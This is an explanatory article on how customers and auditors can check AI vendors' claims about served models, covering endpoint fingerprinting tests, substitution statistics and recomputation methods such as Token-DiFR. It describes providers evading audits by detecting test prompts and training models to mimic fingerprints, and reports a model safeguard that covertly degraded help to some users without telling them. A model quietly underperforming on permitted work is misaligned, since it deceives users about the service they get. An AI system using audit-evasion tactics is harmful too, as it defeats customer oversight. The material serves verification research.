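# Checking what AI vendors say about deployed systems: audits, logs and proof of which model was served

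## What vendors claim and what each claim would take to check

A large language model is a computer program that writes text in reply to text it receives. Most people and organisations that use one don't have a copy of it, and instead send their questions over a network to a company that runs the model and returns the answers. Nearly everything else they know about the model comes from vendors, including its name and version, its test scores and a report on its risks.

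Checking such claims from outside is a young field. In *From Models to Services*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) classified 120 studies on the security of model services. Only seven dealt with what they call service integrity, roughly whether customers get the model and billing they contracted for. They also reviewed seven groups of standards and regulations, including the EU AI Act, and found none that requires a way for customers to verify which model processed a request or how much usage the seller billed.

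### How a request reaches a model and comes back

The developer is the organisation that trains a model. Training produces a very large file of numbers, the weights, which determine how the model responds. Engineers call each saved version of this file a checkpoint, and training yields many of them. The provider is the organisation that loads a checkpoint onto servers and answers requests to it. Developer and provider can be the same company. Anthropic develops Claude and serves it both directly and through Amazon's and Google's clouds, on three kinds of chip, according to its 2025 engineering report *A postmortem of three recent issues*. Weights are open if the developer offers them for download, and closed if it keeps them to itself. Anyone with enough hardware can be a provider of an open model, but that can take a lot of hardware. *Ventor-QTest* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) cites a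 deployment guide for the open model Kimi K2 in which the smallest set-up for long inputs takes 16 high-end processors. Many customers therefore rent open models from a provider.

Suppose a clerk types a question into an office application. The application adds a system prompt (standing instructions that the clerk never sees) and perhaps some documents, then sends everything to an endpoint, the network address for a named model. That address may belong to a reseller or a gateway, a service that relays requests to one or more providers and can alter them on the way. The provider's software checks the account, applies content filters, batches the request with those of other customers and passes it to the model. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. The serving software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is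 complete. The temperature setting controls how random the pick is. At zero the software takes the most probable token, and higher settings give unlikely tokens more of a chance. The same model can therefore give two different answers to the same question, which makes it harder to compare an endpoint with anything else.

Providers also choose a numerical precision. Quantization means storing or computing with the model's weights in fewer bits, such as 4 or 8 instead of 16. It saves memory and money, but it slightly shifts the model's output probabilities, sometimes enough to change answers.

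The clerk sees only text, but the application's programmers also see a model name, a token count and the time the answer took. Some endpoints also return log probabilities, which are the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens in its answer and to a few runners-up. A tester can learn much more from these than from text, but not every provider returns them. In March 2025, OpenAI and DeepSeek returned them for the top 20 candidates for each token, while Anthropic and Amazon's Bedrock service returned none, according to a list of eleven providers in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025).

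The model name in the response proves little, since the provider controls that field. Asking the model to identify itself is no more reliable. When Cai and colleagues did this, the models named their family and maker but correctly stated their size or precision less than 5% of the time. A one-line system prompt was usually enough to make models from Google, Mistral and Alibaba identify themselves as Meta's Llama.

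### Identity, processing, capability, safety

Vendors (developers, providers and resellers alike) make four kinds of claim, and each needs its own evidence.

In an identity claim, a vendor states which model and version produced an answer. Wu and colleagues describe an advertised model by its family, checkpoint, numerical precision, serving settings and interface conventions, such as the format for calling tools. The first three make up the model's identity, and serving anything else under the advertised name is model substitution, even if unintentional. The natural check is to use statistical tests to compare the endpoint's answers with those of a reference model, a trusted copy of the claimed one.

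A processing claim covers the instructions and settings used with the model and the number of tokens the seller billed. Output can get noticeably worse even when the model itself hasn't changed. In the spring of 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, complained of falling quality, and Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes: engineers had lowered the default amount of reasoning, a bug had discarded the model's earlier reasoning on every turn of some sessions, and a new line in the system prompt, meant to shorten answers, had lowered the score on one evaluation by 3%. Anthropic's API and the servers behind it were unaffected, so an identity test of the endpoint should have passed throughout. Conversely, Miao and Huang (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, found that changed settings alone can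 make an endpoint fail their identity test, and *CertClaim* (2026) criticizes tests that compare a service with one fixed configuration for the same reason. Checking a processing claim requires a record of the full request as the model received it and a token count that someone other than the seller can reproduce.

Zhou and colleagues fold identity and processing into one definition. Let M\* be the model the customer contracted for and S whatever the provider actually runs. For every request x in the customer's workload, two conditions must hold:

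D(S(x), M\*(x)) ≤ ε  and  c(S, x) = π(τ(x))

S(x) and M\*(x) are probability distributions over complete answers, including hidden reasoning, under the published settings. D measures the distance between them, and the contract would have to name the measure used. ε is an allowance for harmless differences in hardware and batching. In the billing condition, τ(x) is the number of tokens the service actually used, π is the published price function and c is the amount charged. A customer cannot detect a breach of either condition from single answers. The billing condition matters most for reasoning models, because vendors charge for intermediate text that the customer never sees. Zhou and colleagues cite work showing that this text is often more than ten times as long as the answer.

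Capability claims are about how well a model performs. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it called the model "the best model for software engineering to date". Anybody with access can rerun a public test, but the result depends partly on whether other systems screen or redirect the tester's requests. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, came with classifiers, separate AI systems that screen requests for risky topics. In Anthropic's own apps, a flagged request went to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the user got a notice. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives two scores that the testing firm Vals AI obtained on a set of graduate-level science questions. Fable 5 scored 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered flagged questions, and 55.56% when every refusal counted as a failure. Both scores are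 correct, but they describe different services with the same name, so a buyer has to know which one they are ordering.

A safety claim covers which risks the developer tested for, what it found, and which safeguards run in the live service. For example, OpenAI states that Astra responds more safely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to difficult requests drawn from real use and from testers trying to provoke harmful answers. Customers can't repeat most such tests with their accounts alone. Anthropic (2026) reports in the Fable 5 system card (a developer's published report on a model's tests and risks) that it had outside evaluators test versions without harmlessness training, which no customer can buy. Checking such results takes a third-party audit, in which an outside body gets non-public access.

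Customers can find it just as hard to tell whether a given safeguard is running. The first version of the Fable 5 card, a long document, disclosed that the model would become less effective when users asked for help building frontier language models, and that they would not be told when this happened. The methods quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* included rewriting the user's prompt and adjusting the model's internal activity. Fortune (2026) reported Anthropic's estimate that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, so a tester who sent 1,000 ordinary requests would probably not trigger it. After an outcry, Anthropic made the safeguard visible and apologised for "the wrong tradeoff" in a statement that the programmer Willison (2026) reproduced on his weblog.

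### An agency, a reseller and five links

A government agency might read a developer's safety report, find it acceptable, and then buy the named model through a reseller. This arrangement is ordinary. In late November 2026, *Buy SI*, the AI purchasing page of the US General Services Administration (GSA), listed "Contact reseller" beside Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok. Under a 27-month agreement that GSA expected to begin in October 2026, agencies pay for ChatGPT by consumption, so errors in the usage count would affect what they pay.

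The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) memorandum *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) covers truthfulness and political neutrality in the language models that federal agencies buy. Agencies must ask the vendor for an acceptable use policy; a model, system or data card; user guides; and a channel for feedback. They may also ask what a reseller has changed, such as by adding its own filters or system prompts. OMB concedes that what an agency can learn through a reseller depends on the developer's willingness to cooperate. The required documents describe the product, but none of them connects that description to the machine that answers the agency's requests.

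Say that staff use the model to summarise licence applications, and an applicant later disputes one summary. For the agency to stand on the safety report in defending that answer, five links must hold:

1. The safety report is accurate.
2. The checkpoint that the developer tested is the one it released.
3. The model that the provider hosts is the released one.
4. That hosted model answered this request.
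5. The stored record matches the answer the agency received.

Even an honest report can become out of date. OpenAI amended its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publication, adding that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. When Anthropic released Fable 5.1 later in 2026, it raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from very low to low, citing recent incidents. An agency still relying on the June report would be using a judgement that the developer has since revised.

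Anthropic states in the Fable 5 card that its results come from the final versions unless it notes otherwise. The card also mixes tests of Fable 5 with tests of Mythos 5, which has the same weights but fewer safeguards. A reader who confirmed that the tested and released weights match would still have to work out which safeguards were in place for each score.

A provider can host the right model on most of its servers and still send some requests to a different one, so proof of hosting doesn't establish which model handled a particular request. A check of the request should also cover the system prompt and settings, because the right model under altered instructions is not quite what the agency bought. The answer alone may not show which model produced it. Claude Code, for example, recorded a switch from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 in a separate log event and not in the answer, so evaluators had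 to search the logs to learn which model had done the work. An agency that archived only the text and labeled it "Fable 5" would have attributed some answers to the wrong model.

### Honest error, cost cutting and deception

A vendor's service may differ from what the vendor claims because of a mistake, an effort to save money or an intent to deceive, and a check that works well for one of these causes may be nearly useless for another.

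Anthropic's 2025 postmortem describes an honest error in detail. From 5 August, a routing fault sent about 0.8% of requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. A routine change on 29 August made the fault worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests. The peak was 0.18% on Amazon's cloud, and the rate stayed below 0.0004% on Google's. Follow-up messages tended to return to the same wrong server, so some users were affected repeatedly while others noticed nothing. Anthropic's own evaluations did not detect the degradation that users were reporting. An outsider running a short test through Google's cloud would almost certainly have missed it too. Good server logs might have revealed the fault quickly, and a provider that has made an honest error has strong reasons to keep and share them.

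Cost cutting is a steadier motive for substitution, because the saving grows with the share of traffic affected. Cai and colleagues list replacing a large model with a smaller one or the original with a quantized copy, along with rerouting when servers are busy. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) gives serving a model at 4 bits instead of 16 as the typical way to save on the same weights. Quantization is not wrong in itself. *Token Arena* (2026), a benchmark of endpoints, penalises only unannounced differences under the same name, not quantization disclosed in the product name with labels such as "FP8" or "Turbo". Random sampling is well suited to catching frequent substitution, but the change in any one answer may be very small and therefore hard to detect.

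Deception is harder to detect because the provider reacts to the check. The worst measured figures come from "shadow APIs", unofficial resellers that offer models in regions where the developers do not sell them. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 endpoints at three such services, and 45.83% failed a check of the model's characteristic responses. On a medical exam benchmark, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% through Google's own service but about 37% through the resellers. The study does not treat such a mismatch as proof of the operator's intent. It also excluded documented channels such as Microsoft's Azure, so its failure rate cannot be applied to an authorised government reseller.

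A provider determined to cheat can also recognise the auditor. Wu and colleagues point out that if the test questions are public, the provider can use a simple lookup table to send those questions to the genuine model and everything else to a cheaper one. Logs that the provider writes itself would have helped with the routing fault, but they do not help here. The agency needs evidence tied to each request, or test requests that look like everyday work, to catch this kind of provider.

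### Open and closed weights

When a model's weights are open, the agency or somebody it hires can download the model and use it as the reference. It can rerun capability tests and many safety tests on that copy, so it depends less on the developer's report and on knowing which checkpoint the developer tested. Hosting and individual requests remain harder to check, because any number of companies may serve the model, each with its own precision and software.

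When an agency uses a model with closed weights, such as Claude or ChatGPT, no one outside the developer and its partners has a reference copy of the model. An auditor can compare a reseller's endpoint with the developer's own, as Zhang and colleagues did, but that only tests the reseller. Zhou and colleagues note that statistical testing of the developer's endpoint can detect drift by comparing present answers with past ones, but cannot show that the model was the right one to begin with. If the developer is also the provider, the agency has only that company's word about the report, the tested checkpoint, the hosting and the routing of each request. The developer could give better evidence while keeping the weights secret, for example by publishing a cryptographic commitment, a short value that fixes the tested weights, and later proving that an answer came from them. Zhou and colleagues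 found that every cryptographic or hardware mechanism they reviewed for protection against the provider needs the provider's cooperation, so customers cannot set this up alone.

Logs and bills are hard to check whether a model's weights are open or closed. A customer can't use a downloaded copy of the model to show that last year's log entry is unaltered, and comparing distributions of answers doesn't reveal how many hidden tokens the vendor counted.

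## Testing an endpoint from outside

A customer can learn something about the model behind an endpoint by comparing its answers with those of a reference model. This kind of black-box test requires only an account and no help from the provider. The same model can answer the same question in different ways, so testers collect many answers from each and test whether the differences are larger than chance would produce.

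The same model can give different outputs on different machines even with the randomness turned off. Cai and colleagues sent 100 questions to commercial endpoints serving two open models, with the temperature at zero, and ran the same models on their own machines. The outputs never matched exactly. Graphics processors round numbers slightly differently from one set-up to another, and a tiny difference can change one token, after which the texts diverge.

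### How Model Equality Testing works

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2025) treats the problem as a two-sample test, which checks whether two sets of text could have come from the same source.

The tester first chooses prompts, ideally ones that resemble the customer's real work. Gao and colleagues mostly used 25 short passages from Wikipedia in five languages and asked the model to continue each one for up to 50 tokens. The tester sends every prompt about ten times to the endpoint and ten times to the reference model, using the same settings. For 25 prompts, this gives about 250 answers from each.

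The next step is to measure how far apart the two piles are. Gao and colleagues use the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD(P, Q) = E[k(y, y′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2 E[k(y, z)]

P is the reference model and Q is the endpoint. For a given prompt, y and y′ are two answers from the reference model, z and z′ are two from the endpoint, and E is the average over all such pairs. The kernel k scores how similar two answers are, here by counting the positions where both have the same token. If the same model wrote both sets of answers, answers from different sets are on average as similar as answers from the same set, and the total is near zero.

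Suppose that, for one prompt, the reference model answers "the cat sat" and "the cat ran", while the endpoint answers "a dog sat" and "a dog ran". The two reference answers have the same word in two positions, and so do the two endpoint answers. Pairing each reference answer with each endpoint answer gives four pairs. Two of them match in one position and two match in none, so the average is 0.5. The estimate is 2 + 2 − 2 × 0.5 = 3.

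To see whether chance could explain an estimate of 3, the tester mixes all the answers together, deals them at random into two new piles, recomputes the estimate and repeats this perhaps 1,000 times. If the real estimate is higher than 95% of the shuffled ones, the tester rejects the claim that the models are the same, accepting a 5% risk of flagging an identical model. In the example, there are only three ways to deal four answers into two pairs, and they give estimates of 3, 0 and −3. The real split gives the highest, but that would happen by chance one time in three, so four answers are too few to reject the claim.

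A test's power is the chance that it flags a model that differs from the one claimed. Against quantized models and models with a watermark (a statistical pattern that marks text as machine-written), Gao and colleagues measured a median power of 77.4% with ten answers per prompt, but the results varied widely. Commercial endpoints often return plain text without token boundaries, so the tester has to compare answers character by character, which is harder. Under that condition, with Llama 3.1 8B as the claimed model, the test always flagged a 4-bit copy and models from other families. It flagged the larger Llama 3.1 70B 75% of the time, but an 8-bit copy only 7% of the time, barely more often than it would flag the genuine model.

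In the summer of 2024 the team tested 31 endpoints at nine companies serving four of Meta's Llama models, and flagged 11. Each audit cost less than a dollar. An endpoint passed if its answers were consistent with Meta's weights at either full or 16-bit precision. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test and several of Amazon's also failed, while those of Microsoft's Azure, Deepinfra and Together passed every test. The paper discloses that Liang is a co-founder of Together and states that no provider saw the results before publication.

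Some of the gaps were large. By this measure, Perplexity's Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo is. The measure can't identify the cause, though. Perplexity's answers varied less than they should have, which could result from either a different model or an ignored temperature setting.

### Subtle and partial substitution

Cai and colleagues repeated the test under conditions that a dishonest provider might choose. When 8-bit copies of the smaller Llama models replaced the originals in every answer, the test's power stayed below 20%. Power was higher for the 70B models under the same full replacement, but it fell to about 5%, no better than flagging endpoints at random, when only 20% of answers came from the 8-bit copy.

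The other text-based methods they tried were no better at this. They trained classifiers to tell four models from their 8-bit copies, and accuracy stayed around 50%, which is chance, although similar classifiers in earlier work had told different models apart about 98% of the time. Benchmark scores also barely changed, with Llama 3 70B scoring 78.17% on a broad multiple-choice exam and its 8-bit copy 77.84%. Even if a score does drop, a provider that doesn't disclose its temperature setting can attribute the drop to that setting.

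Log probabilities gave a much stronger signal, strong enough to expose quantization. But the tester needs the weights to compute what the values should be, and the provider can stop returning them. (With the weights and a cooperative provider a tester can go further and recompute the answers themselves, as the methods DiFR and TOPLOC do.)

### Newer tests and what they cost

Several tests published in 2026 are designed to be cheaper than Model Equality Testing or harder to fool. Two of them rely on the fact that language models are bad at being random. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) reports that Qwen3-Max answered 42 all 30 times it was asked for a random number between 1 and 100, while Claude Sonnet 5 favoured 47 and Llama 3.3 favoured 53. Bruckner built a fingerprint from ten such tasks, including naming a colour, naming an animal and flipping a coin, each posed in four languages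 and answered in one word. The tester compares how often each answer appears with the frequencies recorded from a trusted source. Fingerprinting 165 models cost $34.44 in total.

IRIS, the method in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, trains a classifier to recognise each known model by the random strings and single random picks it produces. Before contacting the suspect endpoint, the tester runs a small pilot on the known models to decide how many requests to send.

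Another approach uses the reference model to score the endpoint's text. In Ventor-QTest, Wu and colleagues send 12 fixed texts 50 times each, record only the next token, and compare the counts with the reference model's probabilities. They also have the endpoint write 20 passages of 500 tokens and calculate how improbable each passage is under the reference model. The long passages are meant to catch a service that is usually right but occasionally far off, which an average would hide.

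*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) also scores every answer under the claimed model. It adjusts for an unknown temperature, then counts the answers that are still extremely improbable. The reasoning is that an unusual setting shifts the scores of the whole batch a little, whereas a substitute model writes a few answers that remain extremely improbable after the adjustment.

*AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares models by the tools they choose and ignores the text they write. Many models now work as agents that call tools such as a calendar or an email program, and some services return only the tool call. The tester offers the model several tools that do the same job under different names, makes a neutral request such as scheduling a meeting, and records which tool it picks. The tester repeats 20 such choices 50 times each to build a fingerprint, then uses MMD with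 shuffling to decide whether two fingerprints differ.

| Test | Requests to the endpoint | Differences caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bruckner | 240 | about 90% of wrong models | about 10% of right ones |
| IRIS, in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* | 80 | 85%, with 30% of answers substituted | 1.7% |
| Ventor-QTest, by Wu and colleagues | 600 for one token, 20 long | six of six outside hosts of a DeepSeek model | none in one check of DeepSeek's own service |
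| API-TAIL, by Mei and colleagues | 200 | median 99%, with 10% of answers substituted | at most 6.9% at any endpoint |
| AgentProv, by Wang and colleagues | 1,000 | 630 of 630 pairs of different models | none in 36 |

The rows cover different models and tasks, so they can't be used to rank the tests. AgentProv's perfect score, for instance, is less impressive than it looks, because Model Equality Testing also separated all 630 pairs. A substitution is easy to detect when one model replaces another on every request.

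Substitution is hardest to detect when the two models are closely related, and a provider trying to save money would probably substitute a close relative. IRIS's 85% excludes 54 of 272 model pairs that the method could not separate well enough, many of them from the same family. Mei and colleagues had the most trouble detecting Qwen3.6-27B when it replaced its successor, Qwen3.8-27B. With long answers and 10% substitution, they detected one host's copy of the older model 69% of the time. They almost always missed the copy on the developer's own platform, even with 25% substitution and 400 requests.

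Bruckner's method needs a direct one-word answer, so he excluded models that always reason before answering, such as OpenAI's o-series, and some flagship chat models that seemed to be doing hidden work. An agency buying one of those models could not use his test in its current form.

### The arithmetic of occasional substitution

If 1% of answers come from another model and the tester can recognise every one of them, the chance that n random checks find none is 0.99ⁿ. This falls below 5% when n exceeds ln 0.05 / ln 0.99, which is about 298.1, so 299 checks give a 95% chance of catching at least one substituted answer.

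No real test detects every substitute. If a test detects only half of them, the tester needs 598 checks instead of 299. False alarms do more damage. Over 299 checks, a test that wrongly flags one genuine answer in 100 has a 95% chance of flagging at least one answer from an endpoint that serves only the genuine model. To bring that chance down to 5%, the test could wrongly flag only about one genuine answer in 6,000.

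*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* gives the general rule. If a share ε of answers is substituted and the tester recognises a fraction q of those, then ln(1/δ)/(εq) checks keep the chance of missing them all below δ. The formula gives 300 for the example above because it rounds up. The rule works only if the substitute sometimes gives answers that the genuine model almost never would. If the two models' answers overlap too much for that, the number of checks grows with 1/ε², so detecting 1% substitution takes 100 times as many checks as detecting 10%, instead of ten times as many.

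The lowest substitution rate Mei and colleagues tried was 5%. At that rate, with 200 requests, their detection rate ranged from zero to 96%, depending on the substitute model. AgentProv detects only much heavier substitution. When Wang and colleagues mixed GPT-4o with the cheaper GPT-4o-mini, the test stopped flagging the mixture once the genuine model answered half of the requests. With GPT-5.4 and its mini version, it stopped once the genuine model answered 40%. A provider could therefore answer half of its requests with the cheaper model and still pass a 1,000-request audit.

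All these calculations assume that each request has an independent chance of reaching the wrong model. In Anthropic's 2025 routing fault, follow-up messages tended to go back to the same server, so a tester who sent 299 messages in one conversation might have made little more than one independent check.

### Honest endpoints that fail

Like a changed setting, a system prompt that the customer can't see can make an endpoint fail an identity test even when it serves the advertised model. Wang and colleagues showed this by changing only the system message of five small models and keeping their weights fixed, so every rejection was a false positive. In 15 trials, Model Equality Testing produced ten false positives, and RUT, a test that ranks each answer among reference answers, produced eight. A system message containing only a single space made three of the five models fail Model Equality Testing.

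AgentProv gave one false positive in the same 15 trials, presumably because changing the tone of the instructions rarely changes which calendar tool a model tends to choose. Fifteen trials on models this small give only a rough estimate of the false positive rate.

Hidden additions to prompts seem to be common. Providers report how many input tokens they processed, so a tester can compare that count with the number expected for the request. Wang and colleagues did this for 75 endpoints on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many providers, and found that 44% departed from the model's official format. Some had evidently inserted a system prompt. The comparison is useful alongside any identity test because it takes little effort and may show that hidden text, rather than a different model, explains a failed test.

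Mei and colleagues widen the definition of an honest endpoint. They run the claimed model under 16 to 19 configurations, with different temperatures, repetition penalties, a default system prompt and lower precision, and set the threshold so that about 95% of honest batches pass under each configuration. When they left repetition penalties out of the configurations, their test flagged the Qwen developer's own endpoint in 26.9% of audits. The wider definition makes every test less sensitive. Calibrated in the same way, neither Model Equality Testing nor RUT detected any 10% substitution in 200 requests.

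Even this test flagged one endpoint in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones, although its operator openly documents adding a system prompt. Endpoints running 4-bit weights passed when answers were short, which is a lesser failure because the set of honest configurations included quantized copies. A customer whose contract specifies full precision would need a stricter test, which would produce more false alarms or require more requests.

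The false-alarm figures are also open to some doubt, because Mei and colleagues classed 26 endpoints as honest based on the providers' descriptions and a brief check of the temperature setting. If one of those providers was secretly substituting a model and its endpoint passed the test, the result would count as a success.

### Providers that recognise the test

The simplest way for a provider to reserve the genuine model for testers is to keep a lookup table of public test questions. Cai and colleagues point out that a provider could also measure how similar a request is to known benchmark questions, and fetch genuine log probabilities when it suspects a test.

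The cheapest tests look the easiest for a vendor to detect, since few real customers ask for a random number hundreds of times. Bruckner replies that a tester can reword and translate such requests without limit, and mix them into normal traffic. That is plausible, but he did not test whether the fingerprint survives rewording, leaving that to later work.

A provider could also train one model to imitate another. Wang and colleagues trained a small Qwen model to copy a larger model's tool choices in 48 scenarios. The small model passed the test on those 48 but failed on 12 it had not seen. Wang and colleagues recommend keeping some scenarios private and replacing them often. This helps, but the provider still sees every request when it arrives. Wu and colleagues point out that a new question prevents the provider from preparing an answer in advance, but not from noticing what kind of question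 it is.

The better defence is to send test prompts that look like ordinary requests. Mei and colleagues draw their prompts from real user conversations, programming and mathematics, and need only one answer to each. An agency could go further by using its own past requests, but it would need a reference model to score the answers, which is easy to arrange only when the weights are open. No test of this kind works against a provider that identifies audits perfectly.

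### What testers have found in the market

Zhang and colleagues found 17 unofficial resellers in the code behind 187 research papers, 116 of which had been accepted at peer-reviewed conferences or journals. Anonymous individuals ran 15 of the 17 resellers, and four of the 17 had shut down before the study ended. Some of the endpoints they tested failed the identity check outright, and another 12.5% differed substantially from the official models. Wang and colleagues cite one endpoint from Zhang's study that was sold as GPT-5 but looked like GLM-4-9B.

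This is a serious problem for safety research. On tests of harmful output, the resellers' scores ranged from somewhat below the official model's to nearly twice as high. A paper that relied on such a service could report a danger, or no danger, in a model its authors had never used.

Results for commercial gateways are mixed. In *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (Internet Measurement Conference, 2026), Lin, Wan and colleagues tested ten of them. They put 55 questions to each model five times and used classifiers, trained on answers from the developers' own services, to decide whether each answer looked like the claimed model's. The classifiers judged that 97% of answers from OpenAI's own GPT-5 service looked like GPT-5's. Nine of the gateways offered GPT-5. For five of them, the share was 89% or more, and for the other four it was 71%,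 48%, 35% and 13%.

A hidden prompt or an altered setting can also make the right model's answers look wrong, so these percentages don't measure the share of requests that went to the right model. Still, a drop from 97% to 13% is hard to attribute to classifier error. The paper masks the gateways' names, so a buyer can't use it to avoid the bad ones.

Lin and colleagues also checked for memory and billing problems, which an identity test would miss. They gave the model facts early in 25-turn conversations and asked about them later. GPT-4o on OpenAI's own service passed every memory check in all five runs. Through one gateway, it passed the check at turn 24 only once and the one at turn 25 twice, which could mean that the gateway was cutting off the start of the conversation or using a weaker model. Eight of the ten gateways charged what their published prices implied for GPT-4o, but one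 overcharged by 7.6% and another by 62.8%. The billing comparison relied on the gateways' own token counts, so it would not have detected inflated counts.

Established hosts of open models are harder to judge because the result depends heavily on the test. Ventor-QTest rejected all six outside hosts of a DeepSeek model. In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, IRIS distinguished 14 of 15 pairs of providers serving the same open model. On nine OpenRouter endpoints, AgentProv accepted seven and Model Equality Testing accepted one. Nobody outside the companies running the endpoints knows which test was right.

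Sensitive tests find differences almost everywhere between endpoints with the same model name. Many of these differences probably come from numerical precision and software rather than a swapped model, so they are weak evidence of cheating. They still matter to anyone who relies on test results from one endpoint and buys from another, because the two may behave differently.

### Closed models and the missing reference

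Testers can't download a closed model's weights, so they can compare the endpoint only with one they already trust or with its own earlier responses.

The trusted endpoint is normally the developer's own. Wang and colleagues compared nine OpenAI models sold through OpenRouter with OpenAI's service, and all nine matched. But Bruckner measured a distance of 0.392 between GPT-4 from OpenAI and GPT-4 on Microsoft's Azure, which is also an official channel. For comparison, two samples of the same model from one source are typically 0.140 apart, and two different models 0.463. He lists updated weights, authorised quantization and caching as possible innocent causes of such gaps. Customers can't tell which service departed from the original, because they have no independent copy of GPT-4 to test against.

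To check the developer's own endpoint, the agency has to compare the endpoint's current answers with earlier ones. The method of Gao and colleagues works unchanged if P is a set of answers collected earlier, for example on the day the agency approved the model. The agency then repeats the same prompts every week or month and looks for a change. It has to start early, because it can't collect past answers later. It also needs to know when the developer updates the model, since the test flags announced updates and silent substitutions alike.

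## Recomputing answers with a trusted copy of the model

Someone with a trusted copy of the model's weights can check a particular answer, whereas a black-box test can show only whether a batch of answers looks typical of the claimed model. The checker runs the same input through the trusted copy and compares the results. If computer arithmetic were exact, any difference would mean that the provider had used a different model, input or setting.

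Even a single set-up doesn't always give the same answer to the same prompt. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which Qwen3-235B gave 80 different answers to one prompt in 1,000 runs at temperature zero.

### Why the same sum comes out differently

The order in which a computer adds a model's numbers can change the total, because it stores them in floating-point form, as a few significant digits and an exponent that gives the scale. A machine that keeps three digits rounds 1,230 + 4 back to 1,230, and adding another 4 again leaves 1,230. If it adds the two 4s first and then adds the 8 to 1,230, it gets 1,238, which it rounds to 1,240. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives a more extreme case, in which eight numbers that should cancel to zero gave 102 different totals as the order varied.

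Running a language model involves an enormous number of additions, and the software splits long sums among the processor's cores. The order of the additions can vary because the software splits the sums differently for different batch sizes, and the size of each batch of customers' requests depends on how busy the server is. Many engineers had assumed that the order varied because some cores happened to finish first, but Thinking Machines, an AI company, showed that this is rarely the reason. A server that receives exactly the same set of requests twice normally gives exactly the same outputs, but a customer can't see or control which other requests are in the batch or how the sums are split.

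Hardware adds further variation. *Hawkeye* (2026) lists rounding rules and the order of accumulation among the details that chip makers leave unspecified.

One response is to record enough to repeat the arithmetic exactly. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, got bit-identical results by fixing the processor model, software versions, quantization format, division of work among processors and batch size. The content of other customers' requests made no difference. The exception was an older routine for some quantized models, in which the cores add their results in order of arrival. Cankaya also wrote a program that reproduces the rounding of four kinds of NVIDIA processor on an ordinary CPU, and checked it on a complete pass through a small Qwen model. A verifier may therefore not need the provider's hardware, but the provider would have to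 log the batch size at every step.

Providers can also make the arithmetic independent of batch size. Cankaya cites a throughput loss of about 20% for one set of routines that does this, but also cites DeepSeek's report that its own routines add minimal overhead. *LLM-42* (2026) describes another method, in which the server generates tokens at normal speed, rechecks them in batches of fixed shape and rolls back if any differ. Exact matches matter most when even a small tolerance is dangerous. *EigenAI* (2026) describes a system that settles disputes by comparing independent reruns, where one stray bit could make an honest operator look dishonest. Cankaya is concerned with rival states monitoring each other's data centres, where a cheater could hide messages or unreported work within the permitted error.

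A customer who mainly wants to know whether a provider has swapped in a cheaper copy of the model can accept some difference between the provider's answers and the recomputed ones. The customer then has to decide how large a difference to treat as harmless.

### Token-DiFR, step by step

Karvonen and colleagues' main method, Token-DiFR (token divergence from reference), relies on how serving software commonly picks a token. The model gives each candidate token a raw score, called a logit. The software adds a random number, scaled by the temperature, to each logit and picks the candidate with the highest total. The random numbers come from a seed, so a verifier with the same seed and sampling code can recreate them.

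The verifier feeds the prompt and the provider's whole answer into the trusted copy in one pass. At each position, the copy computes its logits from the provider's earlier tokens, so one early difference can't send the two texts in different directions. Reading a finished answer also typically runs three to five times as fast as writing one. The verifier then adds the recreated random numbers and scores each token:

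δ = (ℓ[t̂] + T·g[t̂]) − (ℓ[t\*] + T·g[t\*])

Here t\* is the provider's token and t̂ is the one the verifier would have picked. ℓ is a token's logit, g is its random number and T is the temperature. The score is zero if the two tokens are the same. Software often discards unlikely tokens before picking one. If the verifier's copy would have discarded the provider's token, the score would be infinite, so the verifier caps all scores.

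Suppose the provider's answer is "The licence lapsed" and the temperature is 1:

| Provider's token | Logit + random number | Verifier's pick | Logit + random number | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 5.0 + 0.4 = 5.4 | The | 5.0 + 0.4 = 5.4 | 0 |
| licence | 3.00 + 0.20 = 3.20 | permit | 2.50 + 0.71 = 3.21 | 0.01 |
| lapsed | 1.5 + 0.1 = 1.6 | expired | 4.0 − 0.3 = 3.7 | 2.1 |

The second token was nearly tied with another, so a slight rounding difference on the provider's machine could have changed which one was chosen. Rounding is unlikely to explain the third. In honest runs of Llama 3.1 8B, fewer than one in 10,000 tokens scored as high as 2.1, excluding tokens that the verifier's copy would have discarded.

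Three tokens are too few for a verdict. In most of the honest set-ups that Karvonen and colleagues tried, the verifier picked the same token at least 98% of the time, but even 4-bit copies matched on 92% or 93% of tokens. Because the evidence comes from the few tokens that differ, the verifier averages the scores over a large batch and compares the average with a threshold set from honest runs.

### How much Token-DiFR detects

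Karvonen and colleagues report detection as AUC, the area under the curve of detection rate against false-alarm rate. This is the chance that a randomly chosen faulty batch scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect separation. With 300 tokens per batch, they detected a 4-bit copy of Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of their three models, with an AUC of 0.9993.

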